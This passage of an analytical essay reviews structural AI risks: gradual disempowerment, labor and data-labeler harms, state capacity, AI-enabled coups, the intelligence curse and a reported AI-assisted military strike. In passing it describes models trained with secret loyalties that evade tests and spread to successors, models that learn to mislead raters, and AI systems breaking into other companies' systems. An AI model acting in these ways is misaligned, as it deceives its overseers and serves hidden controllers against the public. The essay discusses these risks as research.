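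Kulveit and colleagues respond to differences between countries by pointing to competition. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to keep their citizens influential, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least power. Companies would have similar reasons to get around any rule that costs them money. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on technological determinism by Allan Dafoe, who argued that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even when everyone is free to choose locally. Jedlička cites the same paper when defining the mistake of technological determinism. A defender could therefore accept part of the charge and reply that competition determines the outcome. Carlsmith's example of human cloning suggests, though, that competition has limits.

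*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) goes further and argues that institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, after which nobody can contest their decisions. This explains how disempowerment could become permanent, but does little to answer Jedlička's doubt that people would let institutions get that far.

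Jedlička's own examples also partly support the defender. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. The English monarchy similarly lost power despite resisting. Charles I fought a war against Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne in 1688, and today the government acts in the king's name while he decides very little. The decline was uneven and violent, as Jedlička would expect, but resistance didn't preserve royal power.

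The disagreement is largely about timing. Workers and voters still have leverage and will lose it only after AI has replaced them. But if wages rise during early automation, as in the model based on Korinek and Suh's work, many people will have little reason to object until it is too late. Jedlička would have to answer that fear of what AI will do can mobilize people before they are worse off. It is an open question whether it can mobilize enough people, in enough countries at once.

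### Do the authors' disciplines explain the omission?

Kulveit and colleagues list no affiliations with sociology or history departments. Krueger and David Duvenaud are machine learning researchers, and the others' affiliations include a forecasting platform and a British research funding agency. People with this background may find it more natural to describe society as a system that optimizes for something than as groups in conflict.

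But "Gradual Disempowerment" cites political scientists, economists and anthropologists, and says that the problem needs sociology too. It also draws on the same sociologist as Jedlička, Charles Tilly. It uses his 1990 book to argue that states became more responsive because they needed their citizens, while Jedlička cites his 1978 work on how people mobilize. Region doesn't explain the difference either, since Kulveit and Jedlička both work in Prague.

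Discipline doesn't distinguish the other authors either. Kasirzadeh and Bales are philosophers, and Jedlička works at a philosophy institute. Bales includes political conflict, drawing on work by Peter Turchin, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, but only conflict that makes things worse. Bales explains that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, but sets such possibilities aside to look for ways that things could go badly wrong, as NASA does before a space mission.

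This purpose explains the omission better than training does. Looking only for failures is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but it can't show how likely a catastrophe is, because it leaves out the helpful responses. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50 percent chance, on top of other risks, that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and goes extinct as a result. Anyone defending a number that high has to estimate how often resistance would succeed.

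The structural models widened what the AI safety community worries about, but some of their authors share its funders and friends, and these ties may still matter. Bales wrote the polycrisis paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which got most of its money from Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures. Bales also thanks Raymond Douglas in it, one of two lead authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

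### Attempts to measure it

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular content that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Such measures can mislead because, as *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, many proposals fail to distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. A measure of AI adoption would count a small business that uses AI to challenge a tax bill the same as a tax office that uses AI to reject the challenge.

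Moon and Boudreaux (2026), researchers at RAND, avoid part of this problem in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* by looking at who can settle a decision. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide, in which a coalition is decisive if its members can determine the result by agreeing with one another. Suppose a tax office has a five-member appeals panel that decides by majority. If two members are AIs, the three humans can still outvote them. If the office replaces one more human, the three AIs can decide every case without human support. The last replacement looks no more important than the earlier ones, so Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking the human share of decisive coalitions over time.

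A human majority in formal votes can hide a loss of control, because people who always follow the AI's advice aren't deciding much. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests also measuring how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision a system handles. But a low override rate could mean either that people have stopped checking or that the AI is usually right.

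*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's actual use of chatbots, examining whether a conversation distorts someone's picture of reality, leads them to value judgments that aren't really their own, or moves them to act against their values. Taking an AI's advice doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. Competition links these effects to the larger model. If teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values but still outcompete people working alone, more of the economy and culture will depart from those values too. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares these patterns with a set of goals for teaching people about AI. The goals address the three distortions fairly well but do less about emotional attachment and reliance, which can make the distortions worse.

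Military uses may be especially hard to monitor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that commanders could give up authority before anyone detects the change, and says that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment.

Moon and Boudreaux's other recommendation, which comes closest to testing Jedlička's objection, is that organizations assess whether they could return decisions to people. Returning them requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The tax office could test this by giving all appeals to human staff for a month. If the staff couldn't cope, a protest against the AI system might win a new law, but people still couldn't take over the appeals again.

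## Labor as a safety risk

In the gradual models, lost work matters mainly because people lose influence along with it. Many people also consider it a harm in itself, but they often treat three different harms as one. In the invented tax office, the authority might stop hiring junior examiners. The remaining examiners might work under software that times every case, with little power to object because the agents could replace them. A contractor abroad might pay people a few dollars an hour to label old tax returns for training the agents.

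Labor economists mostly study hiring and pay, and scholars of industrial relations study bargaining and control at work. Marxists and other critics of political economy ask who profits from cheap labor like the contractor's. Keeping these harms separate is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others; retraining the juniors, for example, wouldn't raise the labelers' pay.

### The argument for including work

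Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, argue that safety researchers focus too narrowly on misuse and extinction, and that the greatest immediate danger may be to people's livelihoods. They list six harms. Developers release poorly tested models and leave others to deal with the consequences, which the paper calls "technical debt", a programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. Companies automate faster than workers can adapt. AI firms concentrate wealth, and poorer countries come to depend on technology they have no say in. Students who rely on AI learn less, and companies train models on books and pictures without paying the people who made them.

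The paper's main economic mechanism, which concerns saving, implies that AI can harm people who never lose their jobs. Economists often assume that people save in good years and draw on the savings later to keep their spending steady over a lifetime, which requires a rough idea of future income. If AI makes careers unpredictable, workers may save more out of caution, and those who can't borrow have to cut back whenever their pay falls.

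Hazra and colleagues want better unemployment insurance and retraining, more competition and openness in AI, better detection of AI-written text, compulsory watermarks, royalties for creators, and a bigger role for workers in making policy. The royalty scheme they favor uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each contributor the average of what they add across every order in which the contributions could be made. Suppose a model trained on Ann's novels alone would earn $60, one trained on Ben's alone would earn $20, and one trained on both would earn $100. Ann adds $60 if her novels come first and $80 if they come second, so she gets $70. Ben adds $20 or $40, so he gets $30.

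This is a position paper, with much more argument than measurement. Its most prominent figures come from other researchers, who found that freelance job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to posts for manual work after ChatGPT's release, and that posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared. Clients can drop freelancers much more easily than employers can close departments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found smaller effects four months after ChatGPT's release, when writing jobs on one platform had fallen by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Hazra and colleagues also rely on a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI helped top scientists more than others. In May 2025, a month after their paper appeared, MIT announced that it had no confidence in that study's data.

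They present three opposing views but answer only one, that AI safety should deal only with catastrophe. They reply that economic damage can accumulate into a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh argues. They do not answer the view that markets will adapt, as markets did after the Industrial Revolution. Labor economists have spent the past few years testing that view.

### Jobs and pay

AI that takes over part of a job doesn't necessarily reduce the number of jobs. If software halves the time an accountant needs for a tax return, a firm can serve the same clients with half as many accountants, but if lower prices double its clients, it needs as many accountants as before. The effect on jobs depends on how strongly customers respond to price and on whether the remaining work still needs people.

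The most closely watched evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed jobs and rose by 10 percent in less exposed ones. This left employment in the exposed group 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the losses were concentrated in jobs where AI does tasks in place of people. Employment was flat or rising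 in jobs where workers mainly use AI to help with their own tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The OECD (2026) also notes that the job market for young people in rich countries began to worsen before large language models arrived, and says current evidence does not show that AI is responsible. In *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, Hernaes and Kostøl (2026) use data on all private-sector employment in Norway and find almost no difference, with growth of 0.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 percent in the least exposed.

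*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews the possibility that a general hiring freeze could also produce a misleading pattern. Workers leave the 22-to-25 group when they turn 26, so the group shrinks if few newcomers replace them, even if AI plays no part in employers' decisions. But this would explain the American gap only if the freeze was worse in jobs exposed to AI, and the gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms. AI has probably made it harder for some young Americans to get a first job, but it has not yet visibly reduced overall employment.

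Economists disagree about how AI will affect employment. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, reported in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. Some expect companies to adopt AI slowly. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that they could profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks within ten years.

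In July 2026, however, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short statement calling for urgent preparation. They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Acemoglu and the other co-directors of the MIT Stone Center signed it. Brynjolfsson helped organize it, and a month later he and his coauthors again reported no widespread displacement. The two positions are compatible because the statement concerns much more powerful AI, while payroll records reflect the AI that companies have used so far.

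### Bargaining power and control at work

Workers can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs. An employee who is hard to replace has more leverage when asking for a raise. Once an AI system could plausibly do the work, the employer can refuse more easily, even if it never buys the system. Software also lets a manager who could once check only a few cases a week score every case, and the manager may use the scores to speed everyone up. If the software also breaks skilled work into simple steps, almost anyone can do it, and the skilled worker loses more leverage.

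Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that speakers at the June 2026 convention of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, attacked "bossware" (software that monitors employees), discriminatory algorithms and digital copies of performers. The president of National Nurses United accused billionaires of wanting to "de-skill" and replace nurses. Unions have a stake in the matter, and their complaints don't show how common these practices are.

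A large loss of bargaining power should eventually show up in base pay, but the pay data give little evidence of one so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have adjusted how many young workers they hire rather than base pay. However, base pay excludes bonuses, and payroll records don't show how fast people have to work or how closely managers watch them.

Freelance creators may be in a weaker position than employees. Hazra and colleagues describe how the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a single, non-negotiable payment of $2,500 to include a book in an AI company's training data. An author can refuse, but has little hope of getting better terms alone. Screenwriters, who have a union, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Industrial relations scholars prefer collective agreements to Hazra and colleagues' retraining programs because an agreement,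 like the screenwriters', can restrict what an employer does with AI before anyone needs retraining.

### The people who label the data

AI systems also depend on workers their users never see. People write sample answers, rank a model's responses and mark violent or sexual text so that a filter can learn to block it. Critics in the Marxist tradition consider this ordinary exploitation, because the company that owns the model keeps the difference between what the work is worth to it and what it pays the workers. The company can also keep wages low by moving the work to countries where people have few alternatives. The labor is easy to forget because a chatbot seems to work by itself.

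In the best-known case, *TIME* reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing firm Sama to label descriptions of abuse and violence. The contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, while the Kenyan workers took home about $1.32 to $2. Sama replied that its rate also had to cover buildings, benefits and other staff, and that workers could earn up to $3.74. Even $3.74 is less than a third of the contract rate. Some workers said the labeling had traumatized them.

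This case shows what can happen but not how common it is, and ADP's American payroll data doesn't cover workers in Nairobi. Silva and Oduro's count of ethics papers showed that academic attention has been limited too. Hazra and colleagues discuss novelists and illustrators at length but don't mention labelers or moderators, although they use the term "data colonialism" for the dependence of poorer countries.

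Safety researchers also have a technical reason to care about this work. Developers train models on people's ratings, and a study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Hazra and colleagues, found that such training can teach a model to persuade its raters that wrong answers are right. A rater with a quota and a few minutes per answer is easier to fool than one with time to check. Bad working conditions could therefore contribute to misalignment, but the case for improving them doesn't depend on that.

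### Why safety models left out unemployment

Some warnings about AI have included job loss. The 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs", just before it asked about losing control of civilization. But few threat models examined job loss in detail. People usually explain this by saying that unemployment is a matter for ordinary policy, that it is reversible, and that economists already study it.

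Much of what Hazra and colleagues propose is work for governments, which have ministries, taxes and insurance schemes for unemployment. Machine learning researchers have no special ability to design unemployment insurance. But developers make some of the relevant choices, such as whether to sell a tool that helps a junior accountant or one that replaces the accountant. That choice matters a great deal if the pattern in the ADP data reflects AI's influence. Ordinary policy may also fail if wages collapse, because a government that taxes wages to support the unemployed would run short of money.

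One good reason to rank a recession below an AI takeover is that employers can start hiring again, whereas people can't regain power they have permanently lost. But a hiring freeze gets harder to reverse the longer it lasts. The tax office, for example, would eventually have no experienced examiners left. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, compares AI with the North American Free Trade Agreement, which many people blame for factory jobs that never came back.

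*Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk*, a forum post by a former hedge fund analyst, argues against waiting for a different reason, which is that mass unemployment could weaken governments just when they need to respond to dangerous AI. Badly timed unemployment could do this even if the jobs later came back. The post gives a personal guess of a 30 to 50 percent chance that real unemployment will reach at least 20 percent within 20 years.

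The post also claims that such unemployment would kill more than a million people a year, but this is much less convincing. The claim relies on a finding that a one-point rise in unemployment raises deaths by about 2 percent, which the post treats as nearly settled. However, the economist Christopher Ruhm found in 2000 that American death rates fell slightly when unemployment rose. The post also compares a 50 percent chance of 50 million deaths with a 0.5 percent chance of 5 billion. This comparison is clear, since both come to 25 million expected deaths, but a longtermist would still give priority to the second because losing most of humanity might ruin the long-term future too.

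Economists already study how AI affects employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite more than two dozen recent studies, so another safety researcher measuring job losses would probably add little. But those studies mostly measure the effects of existing AI on existing jobs. Anton Korinek, an organizer of the July statement, told Lichtenberg (2026) that economists are "driving in the fog" about what happens next. Safety researchers are used to reasoning about systems that don't exist yet, so they could help analyze a future in which AI does nearly all work better than people.

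### Unions, Sanders and superintelligence

Unions mostly object to AI for reasons that don't depend on catastrophe, but like the AI safety community, they dislike a race. At a press conference with Senator Bernie Sanders in spring 2026, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous", according to Shapero, in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. Unions and AI safety groups also cooperate. The Economic Policy Institute's *40 Organizations* (2026) lists several large unions, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation among the signatories of a letter asking Congress to put workers at the center of AI legislation. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaign on catastrophic risk.

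Sanders connects jobs and extinction more directly. In March 2026 he introduced a bill to stop construction of AI data centers. In its findings, the draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) cites predictions of mass job loss alongside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes people out. Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws requiring AI products to be approved before release, preventing job displacement and sharing the companies' wealth. On this view, both risks arise because a few rich owners decide how fast AI develops. In June, Sanders proposed giving the public a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies.

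Some of the numbers behind this case are poor. According to the Congressional Record, Sanders told the Senate that a report from his staff projected the loss of nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, including those of 89 percent of fast food workers. His staff had produced the projections with ChatGPT.

Unions also don't agree with Sanders on everything. Leaders at the AFL-CIO convention opposed the data center moratorium because building trades unions expect well-paid work constructing the centers. Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO argued that the country could build them responsibly, Axios reports. Class interest therefore doesn't predict a single position on AI, since data centers can employ electricians while the AI they run displaces office workers.

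The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, relies much more on the misalignment model. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also ban "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive humans or to help design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

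The summary doesn't mention jobs. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office argues from AI models that broke into other companies' systems and from companies' admissions that they don't fully understand their technology. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Political background doesn't easily explain why Sanders, a left-wing politician with decades of ties to unions, arrived at a threat model much like Carlsmith's.

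The bill could protect some jobs, because a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is also the kind that could replace the most workers. The ban would apply even if the system were perfectly obedient. But a company could still use a narrow system to replace its whole customer service department. The bill's summary doesn't mention bargaining, monitoring or the pay of data workers.

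In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders listed job security among several harms but put the future of humanity above them (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026. He plans to reintroduce it in 2027 (Curi, 2026, *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*).

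### What AI companies track

AI companies now measure economic disruption, but the leading companies' safety frameworks don't make it a reason to hold back a model. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index that estimates which work tasks people use Claude for, and whether Claude does the task or helps the person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the index to separate jobs that AI automates from jobs it complements. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the July statement. But Anthropic's 2026 policy has no threshold for unemployment, and OpenAI's framework for European and Californian rules doesn't include it among its risks.

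A practical reason for this is that a company can test before release whether a model helps with a biological weapon, but job losses appear months or years later and result from many companies' products and many employers' decisions. No single developer could tell how much of the 19 percent gap it had caused. A developer could still forecast which jobs a new product would automate, publish the forecast and give employers and unions notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, so the company evidently thinks some forecasting is possible.

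## State capacity: governments made too strong or too weak

Most remedies for lost work, from unemployment insurance to a new AI agency, depend on a government that can carry them out. Political scientists call this ability state capacity. It covers collecting taxes, enforcing laws and running services, and they treat it as two-sided because a government can use it to serve people or to oppress them. A tax office that knows what everyone earns can raise money for hospitals, but it can also find out who donates to the opposition. AI could do harm by making a government too strong for its citizens to restrain, or too weak to protect them.

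### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a corridor between two dangers. An "absent Leviathan", their term for a weak state, borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, can't keep order or protect anyone's rights. A "despotic Leviathan" can do both but dominates its people. A country stays in the corridor only while the state and society keep pace with each other. By society, they mean people who can act together, for example through unions, clubs and newspapers.

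Acemoglu and Robinson's *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022) models this formally. An elite builds up the capacity of the state it controls, while society builds up its own ability to organize. The two sides then compete for power, and the winner sets policy. Greater capacity improves a side's chances but doesn't guarantee that it wins. Capacity also becomes easier to add once a side has enough of it. A country's first tax inspectors need training, offices and supervisors, but the next hundred can use what already exists.

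Small early differences can therefore grow into large ones. Acemoglu and Robinson use Prussia as their example of a despotic state, Montenegro of a weak one, and Switzerland of an "inclusive" one, where state and society were evenly matched. In their model, the inclusive state ends up with the most capacity, because a ruler who already dominates society has less reason to build more. Acemoglu told MIT News that despotism also tends to reinforce itself the longer it lasts. Both economists classify China as despotic, a label Chinese officials reject.

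The model implies that the same shock can help one country and ruin another, depending on how strong the state already is relative to society. Suppose AI doubles the number of tax returns a government can check. In a country where clans and local bosses ignore the capital, this could make the state as strong as society and start a healthy competition between them. In a country where the two are already balanced, it could put the state permanently ahead.

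Finding that starting point is hard. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) tries to do it by having a language model list the main events of each period since 1789 and then score the state and society from 0 to 10. For Britain in 1829–1838, Claude Opus 4.8 listed the growth of manufacturing towns and the popular press as strengthening society. It also mentioned that Acemoglu and Robinson use this era as an example of a country in the corridor. The model had evidently already learned how they classify Britain, so its scores are a doubtful test of their theory.

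### Artificial bureaucrats

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the corridor to AI that performs as well as highly skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Bullock studies public administration, Hammond works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Krier works at Google DeepMind. The paper covers individual decisions inside agencies, how agencies are organized, and how voters tell governments what to do.

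Their case for automation is serious. The IRS uses a fairly crude program to start audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. As a result, Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of the audits. A more capable system could take account of unusual circumstances and also work through the complicated returns of the rich, so in this case more state capacity would make the state fairer.

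Easier monitoring changes what a law does. In 2022 an American regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty intersections. Human drivers often do this, and the law forbids it partly so that police can decide when it matters. Software makes every violation visible. A tax authority with enough AI agents could likewise punish every missing receipt, under rules that legislators wrote assuming nobody would enforce them that strictly.

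Bullock and colleagues also expect agencies to become more centralized. If one AI system does the work of thousands of officials and people can control it, very few people will make the decisions unless someone deliberately designs the agency to prevent this. They consider such concentrated power incompatible with a free society.

One of Bullock and colleagues' more hopeful ideas is the "digital twin", an AI model of a citizen that gives opinions or votes on the citizen's behalf. They suggest that using a twin as a proxy would be reasonable if it got the citizen's interests right 99 percent of the time. That holds only if the errors are random. Among a million voters, a 1 percent error rate means 10,000 wrong votes, which could decide a close election if most of them favored the government. They do worry about accuracy, manipulation, and the effect of delegation on human dignity. Another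 problem, in terms of the corridor, is that people who leave politics to their twins get less practice at organizing.

### Coups without collaborators

The most detailed account of the strong-state pathway comes from the AI safety community. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone. Plotters need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and some may refuse. When hard-liners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

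Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that AI could remove this obstacle. In the first, a head of government replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly answer to that leader. Each replacement may have a good reason, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival army. After enough replacements, nobody is left to refuse an illegal order, as in the invented tax office.

The second way is a secret loyalty. A few people at an AI company could train a model to serve them while behaving normally in tests. If that model helps build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might later buy systems that contain it. The third is a small group's exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

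One set of proposals would have developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and to obey the law rather than a particular leader, have outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and have several institutions share access to the most capable systems.

In this threat model, the AI does exactly what its controller wants, which would count as success under the misalignment model. Better alignment could make a coup easier by giving the plotters more reliable tools. But the two dangers can also combine. A plotter with few human supporters must trust AI systems with a great deal of power and has hardly anyone to watch them, which would help a misaligned system pursue its own goals.

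One objection is that human refusal has never been dependable. Soldiers and officials have carried out many unlawful orders, and an AI system that reliably followed the law might refuse more often than they did. That possibility is a good reason to care about how governments design these systems, but I find it less comforting once the design stage is over. A ruler can't quickly change what soldiers believe is right, but might be able to retrain an army's software or get a friendly court to reinterpret the law it follows. Nobody has yet attempted an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence consists of past coups and reasoning about future AI. The American right has long feared an overpowerful state, so this concern could appeal to people who distrust the rest of AI safety.

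### The intelligence curse and the oil states

A government might also neglect its people without anyone plotting against them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse". Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think institutions look after people largely because they need them. If AI did nearly all the work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI companies, and spending on schools would bring it no return. Drago and Laine base this argument on research into countries that depend on oil revenue.

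In the $100 economy from the gradual models, workers earn $60. If owners receive the other $40, and the government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 20 percent, it collects $18 from workers and $8 from owners. If AI then pushes wages down to $20 and profits up to $80, revenue falls only from $26 to $22, but the share owners pay rises from 31 percent to 73 percent. Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil, while corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the corporate tax share to move toward the oil states' level.

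The analogy depends on the research on oil, most of which finds that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and makes conflict more likely in poorer countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in 2011. According to Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, they found that extracting resources doesn't make democracy less likely. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data, which start in 1800, and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that the resource curse has been pronounced since about 1980. In the 1970s, governments in developing countries took over oil revenue that foreign companies had previously kept. So oil seems to entrench rulers when they receive the revenue, and AI revenue might do the same only in countries that can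 tax it.

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It gets about 30 percent of state revenue from oil and has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or over $300,000 per person. One explanation is that it was a stable democracy with a competent civil service long before it found oil. Data on 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015 fit this explanation, since concentrated resources went with a weaker ability to raise taxes except where institutions limited the executive's power. A model summarized by Princeton University has two long-run outcomes, and regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to avoid the curse. But a shock can push even a diversified region into dependence, which is hard to escape.

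This evidence suggests that established democracies have a decent chance, but it doesn't fully answer Drago and Laine. Norway still needs its people, because most of them work and pay tax, and oil can't do their jobs. No resource-rich democracy has had a resource that replaces its workers, soldiers and officials at once.

Competition also weakens the analogy between AI and oil. An oil field keeps its value while its owner does very little, but an AI company has to keep spending because competitors may soon offer something better or cheaper. If competition holds prices down, perhaps no one will collect the huge profits that the argument requires, though those profits might instead go to whoever owns the chips, land and power stations.

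Autocracies don't all behave alike either. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which earned similar resource income per person and had each kept one ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share their wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance would let rulers spot a revolt early. So, at least in autocracies, their argument depends on the strong-state pathway as well as on money.

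### Governments that can't keep up

On the other side of the corridor, AI spreads faster among companies, criminals and ordinary citizens than inside the government. In the invented tax office, a wealthy taxpayer might use AI agents to set up 400 companies in a dozen countries and appeal every decision about them. If the office still relies on 20 human examiners, it may settle for whatever the taxpayer offers. Others hear about this and do the same, and honest taxpayers begin to feel foolish. The office collects less, so it can afford fewer examiners the following year.

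Bullock and colleagues describe some of the ways AI could weaken governments. People could use it to hide money in intricate financial structures or invent false identities, and billions of AI agents might produce more activity than officials can follow. Groups could also use AI to manipulate elections or coordinate an insurgency. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock summarizes the problem more plainly as a dilemma: a government that adopts AI too slowly lets bad actors outmaneuver it, and one that adopts it too fast invites surveillance. The original paper devotes much less space to slow adoption than to fast adoption.

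A government can buy good software and still fail to use its results well. Bullock and colleagues cite a field test in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently, because it had no clear process for following up. A safety regulator could fail in the same way if it received a company's report on loss of control and had nobody who could tell whether the tests were any good.

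Lost revenue makes this worse, especially in countries that import their AI. If half of the $80 in profits from the earlier example went to a foreign company that paid no local tax, the government would collect $14 instead of $22. The country would have the inequality described by the intelligence curse, but its government wouldn't have the revenue. A single global forecast about "the state" can therefore mislead, because the same technology could make governments rich where AI companies pay their taxes and poor elsewhere.

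### The Minab school strike

A government can also gain power and lose capacity at the same time. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Within a month, Livingstone (2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

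Much of what the public knows about the causes of the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, relays its findings that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The cuts had gutted an office responsible for protecting civilians, and the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French account of the same investigation, identifies the system as Palantir's Maven. Both headlines attribute the strike to AI, which goes further than the reported findings.

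The reported findings describe people relying too heavily on a system, which is a different failure from the system malfunctioning. The Pentagon had not released its review when Bloomberg reported on it. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike saw, or whether a fully staffed office would have caught the mistake. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility either, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

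If the reported findings are right, this is a documented case of the weak-state pathway inside one of the world's most powerful institutions. The military could strike faster, but it had fewer people to check its targets. The staff cuts matter whether or not AI caused them. The Yeshiva World reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The software could help if it flags old images, but someone still needs the time and authority to stop a strike.

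### Which pathways have a worked-out model

Carvalho (2025), of the University of Oxford, complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks. Coups are less overshadowed than they used to be. Davidson and colleagues describe who would be responsible for one, the steps involved, and remedies aimed at particular steps, though the company frameworks that METR compared don't list this kind of takeover. This threat model may have come easily to safety researchers because it resembles their existing one, with a human in place of the misaligned AI.

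The intelligence curse is less complete. It has a clear mechanism and a useful historical comparison, but no estimate of how far a state's dependence on its workers must fall before it stops investing in them. It also needs to explain better why voters wouldn't protect themselves while their votes still counted.

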